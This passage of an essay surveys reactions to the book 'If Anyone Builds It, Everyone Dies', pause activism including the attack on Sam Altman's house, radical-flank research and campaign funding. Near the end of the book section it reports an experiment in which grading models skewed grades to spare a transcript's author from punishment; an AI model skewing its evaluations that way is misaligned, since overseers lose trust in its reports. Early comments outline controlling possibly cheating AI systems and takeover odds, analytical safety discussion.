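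Two people in the comments on Shlegeris's review tried to work out what such a plan would require. One of them described a version in which the US government and the leading companies use about two years of lead time:

1. They develop AI systems about as capable as the best human experts, under controls that should hold even if the systems are trying to cheat.
2. They run many experiments, with the AI systems doing much of the work, to make cheating less likely.
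3. They relax the controls as they gain good reasons to trust the systems.
4. They hand the research over to the AI systems, which align their own successors.

The second commenter replied that this plan already includes a deliberate delay in building superintelligence, which is much of what the book asks for. Both put the chance of having more than a year's lead for safety work at about 25 percent. The second commenter concluded that the plan would fail in the other 75 percent of cases, and wanted to use the AI systems to arrange a longer pause instead. The first commenter thought that a ten-year delay might be much harder to get than a two-year one, and that aligning a slightly smarter AI might be easier than getting either delay. The first commenter also guessed that even without much delay, the chance of a takeover might be around 50 percent if companies spent an extra 5 percent of their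 effort on well-chosen alignment work.

The two disagreed about how long a delay the world needs and can get, but neither thought companies should race ahead. Someone who accepts the first commenter's 50 percent figure also has good reason to want more time.

MIRI's defenders say that current alignment work is insufficient, not that it is irrelevant. In the comments on Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill asked how anyone could be confident that it would remain insufficient, even with extra time and help from advanced AI. One commenter asked in return why anyone should be confident that it would be sufficient. That is a fair question when deciding whether to take the risk, because the people who want to build superintelligence are the ones endangering everyone else. But the book claims that disaster is nearly certain, and it is up to Yudkowsky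 and Soares to defend that claim.

### Certain death or an unacceptable risk

Mowshowitz accepts the book's thesis if it adds the word "probably" and is limited to something like present methods and conditions. Shlegeris complained that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between a version with such limits and the unconditional claim in the title. Collier said she would agree with a book called "If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die".

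MacAskill called the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, giving a range of 1 to 40 percent. On a podcast he had put his own estimate between 1 and 10 percent. Kraus (2025), who reviewed the book for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, thought too much was still unknown. Harms wrote that he and some of his colleagues at MIRI were more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

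Most of these reviewers reject the certainty without rejecting the danger:

| Reviewer | On near-certain extinction | On slowing or stopping AI | On the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | Rejects it | Wants the option to slow down later; considers the proposed ban extremely unlikely | Unsure whether it does more good than harm |
| Collier | Rejects it but finds the risk unacceptable | Calls the chip limits draconian | Disappointed by its arguments |
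| Alexander | Much less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares | Said in 2026 that a mutual pause was his first choice | Recommends it to the general public |
| Shlegeris | Rejects it | Wants developers to show that the risk is extremely low; prefers incremental measures | Recommends it, except the last part |
| Mowshowitz | Adds "probably" | Wants everyone to agree not to build superintelligence yet | Recommends it |
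| Marcus | Rejects it | Wants governments to be more concerned | Deeply flawed but worth heeding |

The writer Aella mocked this sort of review by imagining a man who warns the public about an asteroid while his fellow scientists complain that it is moving 20 percent more slowly than he says. Her joke is fair to reviewers who would want the same response at either speed, but less fair to MacAskill, because someone who puts the risk at 5 percent might sensibly choose different policies from someone who puts it at 95 percent.

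### The treaty

Even reviewers who admired the rest of the book often disliked the treaty. Shlegeris called the last part of the book "pretty bad" and advised readers to skip it. He thought its proposals were the wrong measures to push for, though he did not mind their lack of detail. Collier wrote that mainstream safety organizations think the chip limit could not be implemented and would "tank the global economy" if it were.

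Harms asked how it would do that. He argued that eight top chips cost more than $200,000 and hardly anyone keeps such equipment at home. Most people would notice only that ChatGPT improved less often, and governments could still allow medical AI under supervision. He accepted that shares in Nvidia and other technology companies would fall, but did not think this would make the world poorer, because people would only be giving up gains they had not yet received. His argument is convincing for ordinary computer users, but he says little about the workers and lenders who depend on new data center construction.

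MacAskill made three objections to the ban in his original review, part of which a commenter quotes in the LessWrong copy of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thought the ban was extremely unlikely to happen and that it distracted people from more practical work. He also thought a badly designed ban could let weaker developers catch up with the leaders, so that more companies would be racing when it ended. A commenter on Shlegeris's review asked how anyone could catch up if the ban applied to every developer, including the leaders. This point answers MacAskill's objection if the ban is well enforced, but he was worried about a ban that governments implemented poorly.

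MacAskill prefers what he calls an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, which combines many technical and political measures that each reduce the risk a little, including ways to slow AI down when it begins to improve itself. One reader asked how a collection of small measures could delay AI by decades or make it safe, and why they could not include a plan that would work. MacAskill could answer that a delay of decades is unnecessary if his estimate of the risk is right.

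He also often changes his mind about whether AI development should currently speed up or slow down, and when he replied to Bensinger he leaned slightly toward speeding it up. He reasoned that if powerful AI arrives sooner, a chip shortage will limit its self-improvement more, and society will recognize the danger earlier.

The newsletter Nomads & Vagabonds endorsed the first two parts of the book but thought people who expect an apocalypse should compromise to win, since even a 1 percent reduction in risk is worth having. Mowshowitz replied that this depends on what the compromise achieves. Yudkowsky and Soares think moderate measures would hardly change the outcome, so they would rather take a small chance on a measure that might work. Mowshowitz thinks smaller measures can help and doesn't endorse the book's exact demand, but thinks people who believe a treaty is necessary should say so.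 He also doubted that a country or company would achieve anything by pausing alone at that time.

### The book as persuasion

Alexander noticed that moderates and MIRI each believe their honest opinion is also the best public relations. Moderates expect a cautious tone to keep them on good terms with universities, industry and government. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious language and will respond to someone who states the case without hedging.

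Shlegeris thought the book's first two parts were the best explanation of the danger for a general audience. He later became more critical, writing that the main thesis was wrong and that this was a bigger problem than he had thought. People like him who recommended the book had to keep adding that it was overblown and skipped important steps. Another commenter suspected that these critics really agreed with the thesis and were arguing about details. Shlegeris denied this and said that MacAskill, the journalist Kelsey Piper and most of the safety thinkers he respected shared his main complaints.

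Piper wrote in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that all that matters about such a book is whether its central claim is correct. Transformer's *Book Review* called the book a potential wake-up call that was a chore to read. Shlegeris enjoyed the writing. Piper thought the first half was weaker than the second, while the technology writer Timothy Lee preferred the first few chapters. None of these people is the reader Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind, so their opinions of the style are weak evidence of how well the book persuades people new to the subject.

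MacAskill feared that the book could do harm. Readers might neglect easier ways to reduce the risk, accept a dangerous concentration of power over AI, or decide that a decades-long ban was hopeless and give up. He described meeting someone who took the danger very seriously and was rich enough to double the money that philanthropists give to AI safety, but who refused to consider funding it because they thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, which they considered a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time* was a big factor. The conversation illustrates what moderates fear, though it took place before the book came out.

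By contrast, MIRI's staff worried that negative reviews would reassure people. In his reply to MacAskill, Bensinger portrayed him as more or less telling governments to sit back and let AI companies race, and as opposing the monitoring of computing power. MacAskill rejected both descriptions. He called the current situation "f-ing crazy" and said he favored monitoring, though he admitted he had worded his sentence about it poorly. Shlegeris told Bensinger privately that his account of MacAskill was a ridiculous straw man.

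Bensinger conceded that he had been too confident about what MacAskill thought, but maintained that most readers of the review would have made the same mistake, because MacAskill had barely mentioned where he agreed with MIRI. Shlegeris answered that the book itself had emphasized near-certain death instead of the weaker claims they all shared, so a reviewer could hardly be blamed for responding to that. Both complaints are reasonable, because the book's title invites argument about certainty, but a reviewer who fears a catastrophe can still say so first.

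Harms, writing from MIRI's side, replied to a review by the philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, who had rejected the book's thesis. Harms praised the review's good faith and said it got the most important part right.

### Sales, endorsements and second thoughts

The book sold well at first. In the week after publication, Mowshowitz reported that it had reached eighth on Apple's nonfiction list, and second in Britain. Its ratings averaged 4.8 out of 5 on Amazon and 4.3 on Goodreads, although people who buy a book in its first week usually like the author already. Mowshowitz expected it to make the New York Times bestseller list.

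Several specialists praised the book, in addition to the national security professionals whose endorsements Soares described. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed with about 90 percent of it. The physicist Michael Nielsen gave it five stars but saw significant holes in its central argument. His greater worry was that even an obedient superintelligence would be extremely destabilizing. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, who is optimistic about AI, thought the book was overconfident but called it "a much-needed missing piece" because he believed the world was not yet paranoid enough.

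One hostile reviewer has since qualified his main objection. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* had argued that Yudkowsky and Soares never show that a capable AI must come to want things. When he reposted the review, he added that a new experiment by Anthropic suggested this might be starting to happen. Models grading transcripts gave good grades about 74 percent of the time when told that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, but only 3 percent of the time when told that a good grade would.

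The models evidently considered the consequences of a grade, whatever they had been asked to judge. This gives some support to the second step of the book's argument. But sparing somebody from punishment is very human, so the result also fits Collier's suspicion that models trained on human writing will have recognizably human motives.

Alexander and Mowshowitz seem to have changed their views very little. Alexander's 2023 and 2026 estimates of the risk differ only slightly. In November 2026, Mowshowitz was still not fully convinced that doom was almost certain without a pause, which is much the same as adding "probably" to the book's title.

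### Employers, funders and earlier beliefs

If money or employment explained these reviews, people close to AI companies and their donors should have been the most hostile. Zach Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism and sits on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, fits this pattern best. In a thread on X, he criticized the book for treating doom as inevitable. He cited 2022 estimates by AI researchers and skilled forecasters, who put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at roughly 0.4 to 3 percent. Mowshowitz said that the thread misrepresented the book and that it lowered his opinion of how Anthropic was likely to behave.

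Marcus has spent years attacking AI companies, but he also rejected the book's certainty. Shlegeris, whose organization received a large grant from Coefficient Giving two months after the book came out, recommended it to the public. Of all the groups, MIRI's staff agreed most closely with their employer, as one would expect, since two of MIRI's leaders wrote the book.

Reviewers' earlier beliefs about alignment predict their reviews better than their employers do. Those who expected a long period of useful, imperfect AI before superintelligence generally rejected the book's certainty, wherever they worked. Their reasons varied. A commenter who compared the reviews by MacAskill, Shlegeris and Piper could not find a specific objection that all three clearly shared, although Shlegeris said they held similar positions and had emphasized different parts.

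Nobody has surveyed reviewers systematically, and people often choose jobs that suit what they already believe. Shlegeris once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, and about five years before the book he made a similar argument for doom. He then changed his mind about how suddenly AI would improve, and now runs an organization whose research is useful only if there is time to apply it.

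## Whether pause activism has cost governance groups credibility

The charge that activists damage the standing of governance groups implies three predictions, any of which evidence could contradict:

1. People who hear about the activists come to think less of governance groups, or of AI regulation.
2. Officials who have heard demands for a pause, or warnings of extinction, become harder for governance groups to reach and persuade.
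3. Opponents of regulation use the activists to discredit governance groups that they would otherwise leave alone.

Most critics of pause activism have focused on lawful protests and sweeping bills. But violence, or the fear of it, would probably do the most harm to governance groups' credibility, so the movement's two worst episodes are a good place to look for that harm.

### The lockdown at OpenAI

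In November 2025 Stop AI expelled one of its founders, Sam Kirchner. According to the group's public statement, he had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money, and had renounced nonviolence. The member feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. Stop AI blocked his access to the money and told the police. Stop AI says he accepted responsibility when it met him later on the day of the alleged assault. On the morning of 21 November, members found his home unlocked and no sign of him, and the group alerted security staff at the leading AI companies.

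That day OpenAI told employees to stay inside its San Francisco offices, WIRED reported. An internal message claimed that the man had expressed interest in physically harming staff, though a senior security team member wrote that there was no sign of an active threat. Stop AI also said it knew of no specific threat. No attack followed. Kirchner had posted that morning that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He was still missing in July 2026.

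PauseAI US responded that Stop AI was a completely separate organization, and repeated that Stop AI's founders had started it because PauseAI would not let them break the law. PauseAI US requires volunteers to sign an agreement to obey the law and remain nonviolent, and rejects signs that someone could read as a threat. It also disclosed that it had worked with Kirchner on a lawful protest outside OpenAI in February 2024, before he helped start Stop AI.

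Some critics blamed the movement's ideas. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* called for scrutiny of how abstract fears of technology turn into threats against the people who build it. Fear may well have contributed to Kirchner's distress. Wynd Kaufmyn, another Stop AI organizer, said Kirchner had "the weight of the world on his shoulders". But the alleged assault arose from a dispute about the group and its money, and nobody has established that Kirchner planned to attack anyone.

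### The attack on Sam Altman's house

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco, but nobody was hurt. Soon afterwards, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, attempted arson and federal offenses, and he pleaded not guilty.

Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier. PauseAI condemned the attack in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) and said that he had held no role in the group and attended none of its events. None of his 34 messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator then began deleting his messages, which the group described as its normal practice after a ban, but stopped because investigators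 might need them.

The Future of Life Institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day, in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). The attack also drew attention to Stop AI, partly because its name resembles PauseAI's. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that both groups condemned the violence and denied that the suspect had ever been a member.

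Prosecutors and the defense explain the attack differently. According to the federal complaint, police found Moreno-Gama carrying a document that listed AI executives and discussed "our impending extinction" (Mint's *Sam Altman's attacker aimed to kill him and had a hit list*). An FBI official said the attack was planned. His public defender called the case a "property crime, at best" and accused prosecutors of exploiting his mental illness (The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home*). His parents said his mental health problems had begun recently. At a July hearing, his lawyer said he was in acute psychosis during the attack, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026)).

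Both explanations could be true, since a seriously ill man may still get his idea of the danger from what he reads. If the document is his, he believed that AI threatened humanity with extinction. He could have got that belief from PauseAI or from the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which Altman signed. Campaigners and many governance groups warn of extinction, so anyone who blames that belief for the attack has to blame those groups too.

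The narrower question is whether PauseAI missed warning signs. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*, Moreno-Gama's language online became more urgent in the months before the attack, and he once wrote that it was "time to actually act". KRDO reports that he had also brought up violence against technology executives in an online exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast. PauseAI's moderators had no particular reason to know about that exchange, but they saw his posts on their own server and thought one deserved a warning.

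PauseAI argued that a peaceful movement makes violence less likely, because it gives frightened people something lawful to do and colleagues who urge restraint. Kirchner's case gives this some support, since his colleagues noticed something was wrong and called the police. But Moreno-Gama had access to such a community for two years. Nobody can count the people either group has calmed, so two cases cannot show whether the groups prevent more violence than they inspire.

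Transformer found that people who work on AI were quick to condemn the attack, while on Reddit and Instagram many outsiders joked about it or cheered, which was not the reaction governance staff had feared. A journalist selected these comments, so they don't measure public opinion as a survey would, but they suggest that some people were angrier at AI executives than at the suspect. No governance group would want this kind of support. Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* reports that Altman wrote that day that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". OpenAI's statement condemned the violence and called robust debate part of a healthy democracy.

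### Experiments on extreme protest

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) describes six experiments on extreme protest for other causes, including animal rights, abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Participants gave less support to movements that blocked highways or vandalized property. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of the cause itself, largely regardless of their earlier views. They considered the extreme protests immoral and felt less connection with the protesters, so they identified less with the movement.

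The six experiments had 3,399 participants. In *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*, Feinberg told Dolan (2020) that extreme protests against Trump even made people more willing to support him.

These results are a warning to anyone considering disruptive protest. But governance staff worry more about the radical flank effect, in which activists change how people see moderates. People may group the two together and think less of both, or they may find the moderates more reasonable by comparison.

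Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this with 2,772 people. The experiments worked in three steps:

1. Participants read about a first group, whose aims and tactics the researchers varied separately. An animal rights group, for example, might want either better conditions on farms or an end to all eating of animals. It might pursue either aim through peaceful marches or through blockades and property damage.
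2. Participants then read about a second, moderate group in the same movement. Its description was the same for everyone.
3. They rated how much they supported each group.

Roughly 1,100 people took part in the animal rights experiment and 1,650 in a similar one on climate change. Average support for the moderates was higher when the other group used radical tactics rather than peaceful ones, at 5.25 instead of 5.01 in the animal rights experiment and 73.2 instead of 69.3, on a different scale, in the climate experiment. Both differences are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). If the answers follow a bell curve, someone who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more than someone who had read about peaceful ones only about 54 percent of the time.

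Radical aims had no measurable effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment, but they reduced support for the group that held them. In the animal rights experiment, average support for that group was 4.46 when its aims were moderate and 2.53 when they were radical, about twice the difference that radical tactics made.

The distinction is important for AI because PauseAI combines a sweeping demand with lawful protest. If the results carry over, its demand may reduce support for PauseAI but should neither help nor hurt governance groups. That is evidence against the moderates' fear. It is weaker evidence against the campaigners' hope that an ambitious demand will make a modest bill look mild, because Simpson and colleagues asked about support for organizations and general policies, not about which compromise a legislator would accept. Many voters may not think a pause is radical,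 since about half of Americans supported one in 2023 polls.

Stop AI, whose members have blocked office doors, is closer to groups that use radical tactics. The nearest real-world comparison is Just Stop Oil, a British climate group known for disruptive protest. Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 members of the British public before and after a wave of its protests in 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund pays for climate activism, so it has an interest in this result, but the study appeared in the journal *Nature Sustainability*.

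Ostarek and colleagues linked the rise to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. The result was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004), but surveys taken before and after a protest are worse than an experiment at ruling out other causes.

The largest experiment found that extreme protests did not increase support for a moderate climate group. In the preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, researchers showed each person in a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens either one of four protests, ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure, or no protest. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists and for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies.

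Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller studies by Nylund and colleagues. Participants thought less of activists who used extreme tactics, but the researchers found no evidence that this reduced support for the wider climate movement.

| | Participants | Group with extreme tactics | More moderate group | The cause or its policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
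| Feinberg and colleagues | 3,399 | Lost support | | Lost support in five of six experiments |
| Simpson and colleagues | 2,772 | Lost support | Gained about 0.14 standard deviations | No loss found |
| Ostarek and colleagues | 1,415 | | Gained 3.3 percentage points | |
| French preprint | 8,001 | Lost support | No gain found | Lost support |
| Nylund and colleagues | 178 and 511 | Lost support | | No loss found |

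These studies give governance groups little reason to think that disruptive protesters will ruin the groups' reputations, but more reason to worry that protests will reduce public support for the groups' policies. A think tank may keep its reputation while voters turn against the audits it recommends, as French participants turned against a carbon tax.

None of these studies was about AI, so their findings may not apply to it. Friends of the Earth has been famous in Britain for decades, so people could easily contrast it with Just Stop Oil. Hardly any voters have heard of GovAI or METR. Someone who knows only that "AI safety people" blocked a door has no moderate group to compare them with. Simpson and colleagues also warned that their method may have favored contrast, because participants read about one group straight after the other. With more time between the two, people might have associated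 the groups with each other instead.

Public opinion since the violence is a rougher test. Blue Rose Research polling found that AI rose more in importance to the public in one week of September 2026 than in the previous year. If the attack on Altman's house had badly discredited concern about AI, the subject might have lost importance instead. This is weak evidence, because people can find a subject important without trusting the groups that campaign on it. The Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation may also have hidden some loss of support.

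### What British lawmakers signed

ControlAI's results are the best evidence on how officials respond to blunt warnings. In his February 2026 essay "Spectre", Alfour reported that the group had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year and that 112 had backed its campaign. Those supporters signed a statement noting that Nobel laureates and AI company chiefs consider reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They also warned that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and called on Britain to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

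A LessWrong commenter doubted that this was much of an achievement. By the commenter's count, only 35 of the signatories sat in the 650-member House of Commons. The rest were in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The commenter picked five of the MPs at random and searched for their statements on AI. Only one, Ben Lake, had given a speech on superintelligence. Searches for the other four found either nothing or remarks on subjects such as deepfakes and data centers.

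That same month, 33 MPs had signed a motion about the dangers of AI chatbots. The commenter concluded that a fair number of MPs dislike AI, and that it is not very hard to get about 35 of them to sign something critical of it. Alfour replied that he was only showing that the subject was not too extreme for politicians, not reporting on ControlAI's impact. He added that the House of Lords had held two relevant debates in January, one that began with extinction and one about a possible moratorium on superintelligence. The commenter was unmoved because the Lords debate several subjects every working day and have little power.

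Both have a point, because they were arguing about different things. Signing a statement commits an MP to very little and does not predict how she would vote on a bill that AI companies opposed. But an MP who thought her visitor was a crank would probably not sign even a weak statement. ControlAI's figures are therefore decent evidence that groups can talk about extinction without losing access to MPs, though they are poor evidence that such talk changes laws.

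The signatures ControlAI gathered are weaker evidence about a pause, because the statement asked for binding regulation and did not mention a halt. ControlAI got them by combining a campaigner's warning with a governance group's request. Lake's speech also combined the two approaches, since he has met ControlAI but spent much of the speech on experiments by Apollo Research, an evaluator that Alfour has criticized. At least in this case, a campaign group's lobbying and an evaluator's findings seem to have complemented each other.

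### Reputation in Washington

The evidence from Washington is weaker. Members of Congress who privately praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would not endorse it in public. This suggests that openly associating with the idea is still politically risky for them, but not that it has hurt governance groups. Moderate Democrats quickly condemned the Sanders data-center bill, but their criticism was not directed at governance groups. Leicht warned that the damage would spread to more modest proposals, but this was a prediction rather than evidence that it had.

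Events so far have not shown that pause activism cost governance groups credibility. In the six months after the attack on Altman's house, two members of Congress from opposite parties proposed mandatory audits of the leading AI companies, and California enacted two laws on outside checks. Governance groups might have won more without the activists, but officials who had stopped taking AI safety seriously would probably not have proposed audits.

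Governance groups have a reputation problem in Washington, but much of it comes from their own network. Transformer reports that a former Biden administration official told Politico that people on the left there "think EAs are the devil". EAs are effective altruists, whose donors and ideas helped build many of these groups. The same official said Silicon Valley sees them as almost as left-wing as Senator Elizabeth Warren. When researchers asked 17 prominent AI safety experts around 2024 about the field's biggest mistakes, the experts mostly complained about overly theoretical arguments and insularity. Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, thought the field had put too much emphasis on fundraising and back-room deals and too little on its public image.

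A governance group will not fix any of this by avoiding protesters, and it may make the problem worse if outsiders see the group as a private circle of donors and experts who do not want the public involved.

### Whom the opponents attack

If governance groups are vulnerable because of activists, opponents would be expected to focus on the activists, or at least start with them. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) studied the campaign against AI safety that followed Coxon's resignation in September 2026. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts promoting the campaign, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack.

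One argument was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", and another was that AI safety is tied to the "woke left". A third was directed against METR, and a fourth was that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. Versions of these arguments had long existed, but Johnston found that each became much more frequent right after Coxon resigned and Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier. He thinks METR probably became a target because Amodei promised in the essay to admit outside evaluators.

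Many of the most active accounts belonged to people or groups with links to the AI industry or the White House. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, a group of political funds backed by AI investors and executives. The White House account shared a Pentagon post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Other participants had no known ties to the industry, and a few were left-wing critics who consider fear of AI corporate hype.

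Johnston openly sides with the people under attack, and he chose accounts because they were attacking AI safety, so his sample cannot show how many critics draw finer distinctions. It does show what provoked these critics, who became much louder after an engineer resigned from Anthropic and its chief executive proposed outside evaluators. Neither event involved a protest by a pause group, and METR is among the AI safety organizations furthest from street activism.

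Opponents behaved similarly before the violence. In 2023 critics attacked the Horizon fellowship, a low-profile program that placed experts in congressional offices. The industry also campaigned against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future has reported raising more than $75 million, far more than anyone would need to respond to PauseAI. These opponents seem to choose targets that might succeed in regulating AI, whether or not those targets want a pause.

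Pause activists still make some criticism of governance groups easier. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) labeled the suspect an "AI doomer" in its headline, a term that opponents also apply to evaluators and think tanks. PauseAI complained that a handful of commentators had used the attack to portray the wider safety movement as extremist. When WIRED covered the OpenAI lockdown, it accurately listed Stop AI and PauseAI together as groups that had protested outside AI companies, but a hurried reader might not realize that PauseAI forbids its members to break the law.

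Simpson and colleagues expected that their result could reverse if opponents persuaded the public that moderates and radicals were one group. Moderates might then stop benefiting from the contrast and begin to share the blame. The researchers thought moderates could strengthen the contrast by publicly separating themselves from radical tactics, as PauseAI US does with its rules on nonviolence and its public break with Stop AI. Governance groups can do the same without disowning lawful protesters, because radical tactics, not radical aims, changed how the study's participants saw the moderates.

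## What the quarrels have cost or gained each side

Allies who quarrel in public may drive away donors and recruits, or lose time they could have spent on their opponents. They may also catch each other's mistakes and attract people who like a clear position. It is hard to tell which happened here. Pause campaigners and governance groups both grew between 2023 and 2026, which rules out a collapse but shows little else, because AI was also improving quickly and accidents were frightening the public. A group whose budget doubled in those years might have grown more without the feud, or less. Many of the people who quarreled were also protesting or lobbying at the time, so the feud's effects are hard to separate from those of their other work.

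### Budgets and staff

The campaign groups started tiny, and most still are. PauseAI US took in $288,000 in 2024 and spent $249,000, according to Lucido Data's *PAUSEAI US*, which draws on the group's tax filing. The group reported no paid officers. Grantable's *Pauseai Us* lists one grant to the group in tax records, $100,000 from Manifold for Charity in 2024. PauseAI US has since budgeted $440,000 for one year, so Elmore's disputes have not stopped it from planning to grow.

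PauseAI, the separate international group, warned in mid-2026 that it would run out of money in October. It needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to expand as planned, although around 200 people were applying to volunteer every month.

| | Period | Income | Spending | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US | 2024 | $288,000 | $249,000 | No paid officers |
| PauseAI | 2023 to mid-2026 | | Under $600,000 in total | |
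| ControlAI | 2025 to early 2026 | | | 9 to 15 |
| MIRI | 2024 | $2.1 million | $6.5 million | |
| MIRI | 2025 | $4.6 million | $7.7 million | |
| METR | 2024 | $13.6 million | $8.2 million | |

METR spent about 33 times as much as PauseAI US that year (METR's figures are from ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*). GovAI also seems to be doing well. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it called 2025 its most productive research year yet and expected demand for its work to keep growing. Campaigners' attacks have plainly not left these groups short of money, though their largest funder was giving more to the whole field over the same period.

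MIRI is the best before-and-after comparison because it changed sides, in a sense, when its leaders took up advocacy. MIRI's *Financial Statements* show that between 2024 and 2025 it cut research spending from $3.2 million to $1.8 million and raised outreach spending from $1.8 million to $3.8 million. Its advertising spending rose from $250 to about $350,000 in the year Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. Gifts and grants rose from about $600,000 to $2.3 million.

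MIRI's longer funding record makes it less clear that donors rewarded it for speaking out. From 2017 to 2020, when MIRI was doing theoretical research, donors gave it between $4.5 million and $7.6 million a year, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Donations had already fallen to $1.2 million in 2023, before MIRI turned to advocacy. They may have been lower because MIRI asked for less. It received almost $26 million in 2021, has partly relied on its savings since, and spent only $22,000 on fundraising in 2024.

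### Turnout and opinion

PauseAI describes a march of about 300 people in London in February 2026 as the largest AI safety protest until then. Transformer reported that the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco the next month drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The feud may have kept some effective altruists away, but it cannot explain why so few other people came.

Polls cannot show whether support for slowing AI has risen, because pollsters have asked different questions. In 2023 they asked about a pause, which a majority favored. In 2026 NBC News asked voters how they felt about AI and found that they viewed it less favorably, on balance, than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. But someone can dislike AI without wanting a pause. The quarrels are unlikely to have moved national opinion much, because hardly any voters have heard of them.

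### Elmore's break with effective altruism

Individual cases show the feud's costs more clearly. In a farewell post on the EA Forum, Elmore called herself a hypocrite because she had told people they were deluded to think they could change AI companies from within, while she was trying to change effective altruism from within. She accused the movement's members of being complicit in building a technology that could end the world, and said she now saw the movement as part of the enemy. She said she would mute or block many of them, skip parties where she had to be nice to people who worked for AI companies, and turn to "the moral majority who wants to protect the world".

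One reader replied that they had given $30,000 to PauseAI, partly because of her earlier posts, and thought it unwise to write off people like them. The gift equaled about a tenth of PauseAI US's 2024 income. A second donor also called the post unfair. Another reader cited a survey of forum users. In it, 13 percent wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence, 26 percent wanted some kind of pause now, 21 percent wanted a pause if a particular event happened or a threshold was reached, and 5 percent wanted to speed up development.

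Elmore had defenders too. One argued that she was really addressing people who thought AI had a good chance of killing everyone, yet stayed friendly with AI companies or took their salaries. Another disagreed with her but thought she might turn out to be right. Some of the people she was dismissing were giving money to her cause. Neither donor said they would stop, so the exchange does not show that she lost any money.

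### Other gains and losses

The best-known funding refusals do not show how much money the feud cost either side. Open Philanthropy turned Elmore down in 2023, before most of her public attacks on it, and Good Ventures' 2024 cuts also hit groups that had no part in the argument over a pause. MacAskill's rich acquaintance would not fund AI safety because it sounded like stopping AI, and may never have noticed the infighting.

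Other people's quarrels may have hurt PauseAI. When it appealed for funds in 2026, it noted that PauseAI US had separate leaders and a different approach. A reader replied that nobody could judge PauseAI without knowing what its American counterpart had done, and asked for more candor from a group seeking donations. PauseAI promised to give a fuller account later. A donor who dislikes Elmore's methods might hesitate to fund either organization, but the reader did not say whether any had.

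Some criticism has helped the people who received it. In the LessWrong post *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, ControlAI's leaders appealed for a budget of that size. One reader downvoted the post because its title was clickbait and asked whether the group had any record of accurate forecasts. The title was soon improved, and the reader reversed the vote and thanked ControlAI for responding. Bensinger's apology to Open Philanthropy's staff and Alexander's retraction about MIRI were larger gains of the same kind, since both men ended with a more accurate picture of their opponents.

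People have also moved both into the pause movement and into AI companies. Maxime Fournes, who now runs PauseAI, left deep learning after about ten years and worked unpaid for the movement for two years. Carlsmith left a grantmaker for Anthropic. Both said they went where they thought they could do the most good, and neither case is evidence that insults or kindness won anyone over.

### What research on conflict predicts

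*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, December 2023) applied the study of destructive conflict to people who work on responsible AI. It addressed a different dispute, between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who fear losing control of it. Most people on both sides of the pause debate belong to the second group, so the paper's warnings may not fully apply to them.

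Their main warning is about sorting, which happens when people's opinions collapse into two exclusive camps. Members of a sorted camp find it easier to stereotype the other one, and fewer people remain whose mixture of views makes each side intelligible to the other. The result can be "high conflict", in which us-against-them thinking takes over. Bristow and colleagues feared that this would prevent collaboration, let party politics absorb the debate and leave regulation deadlocked. They recommended five remedies:

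1. Build institutions that give different teams responsibility for different risks.
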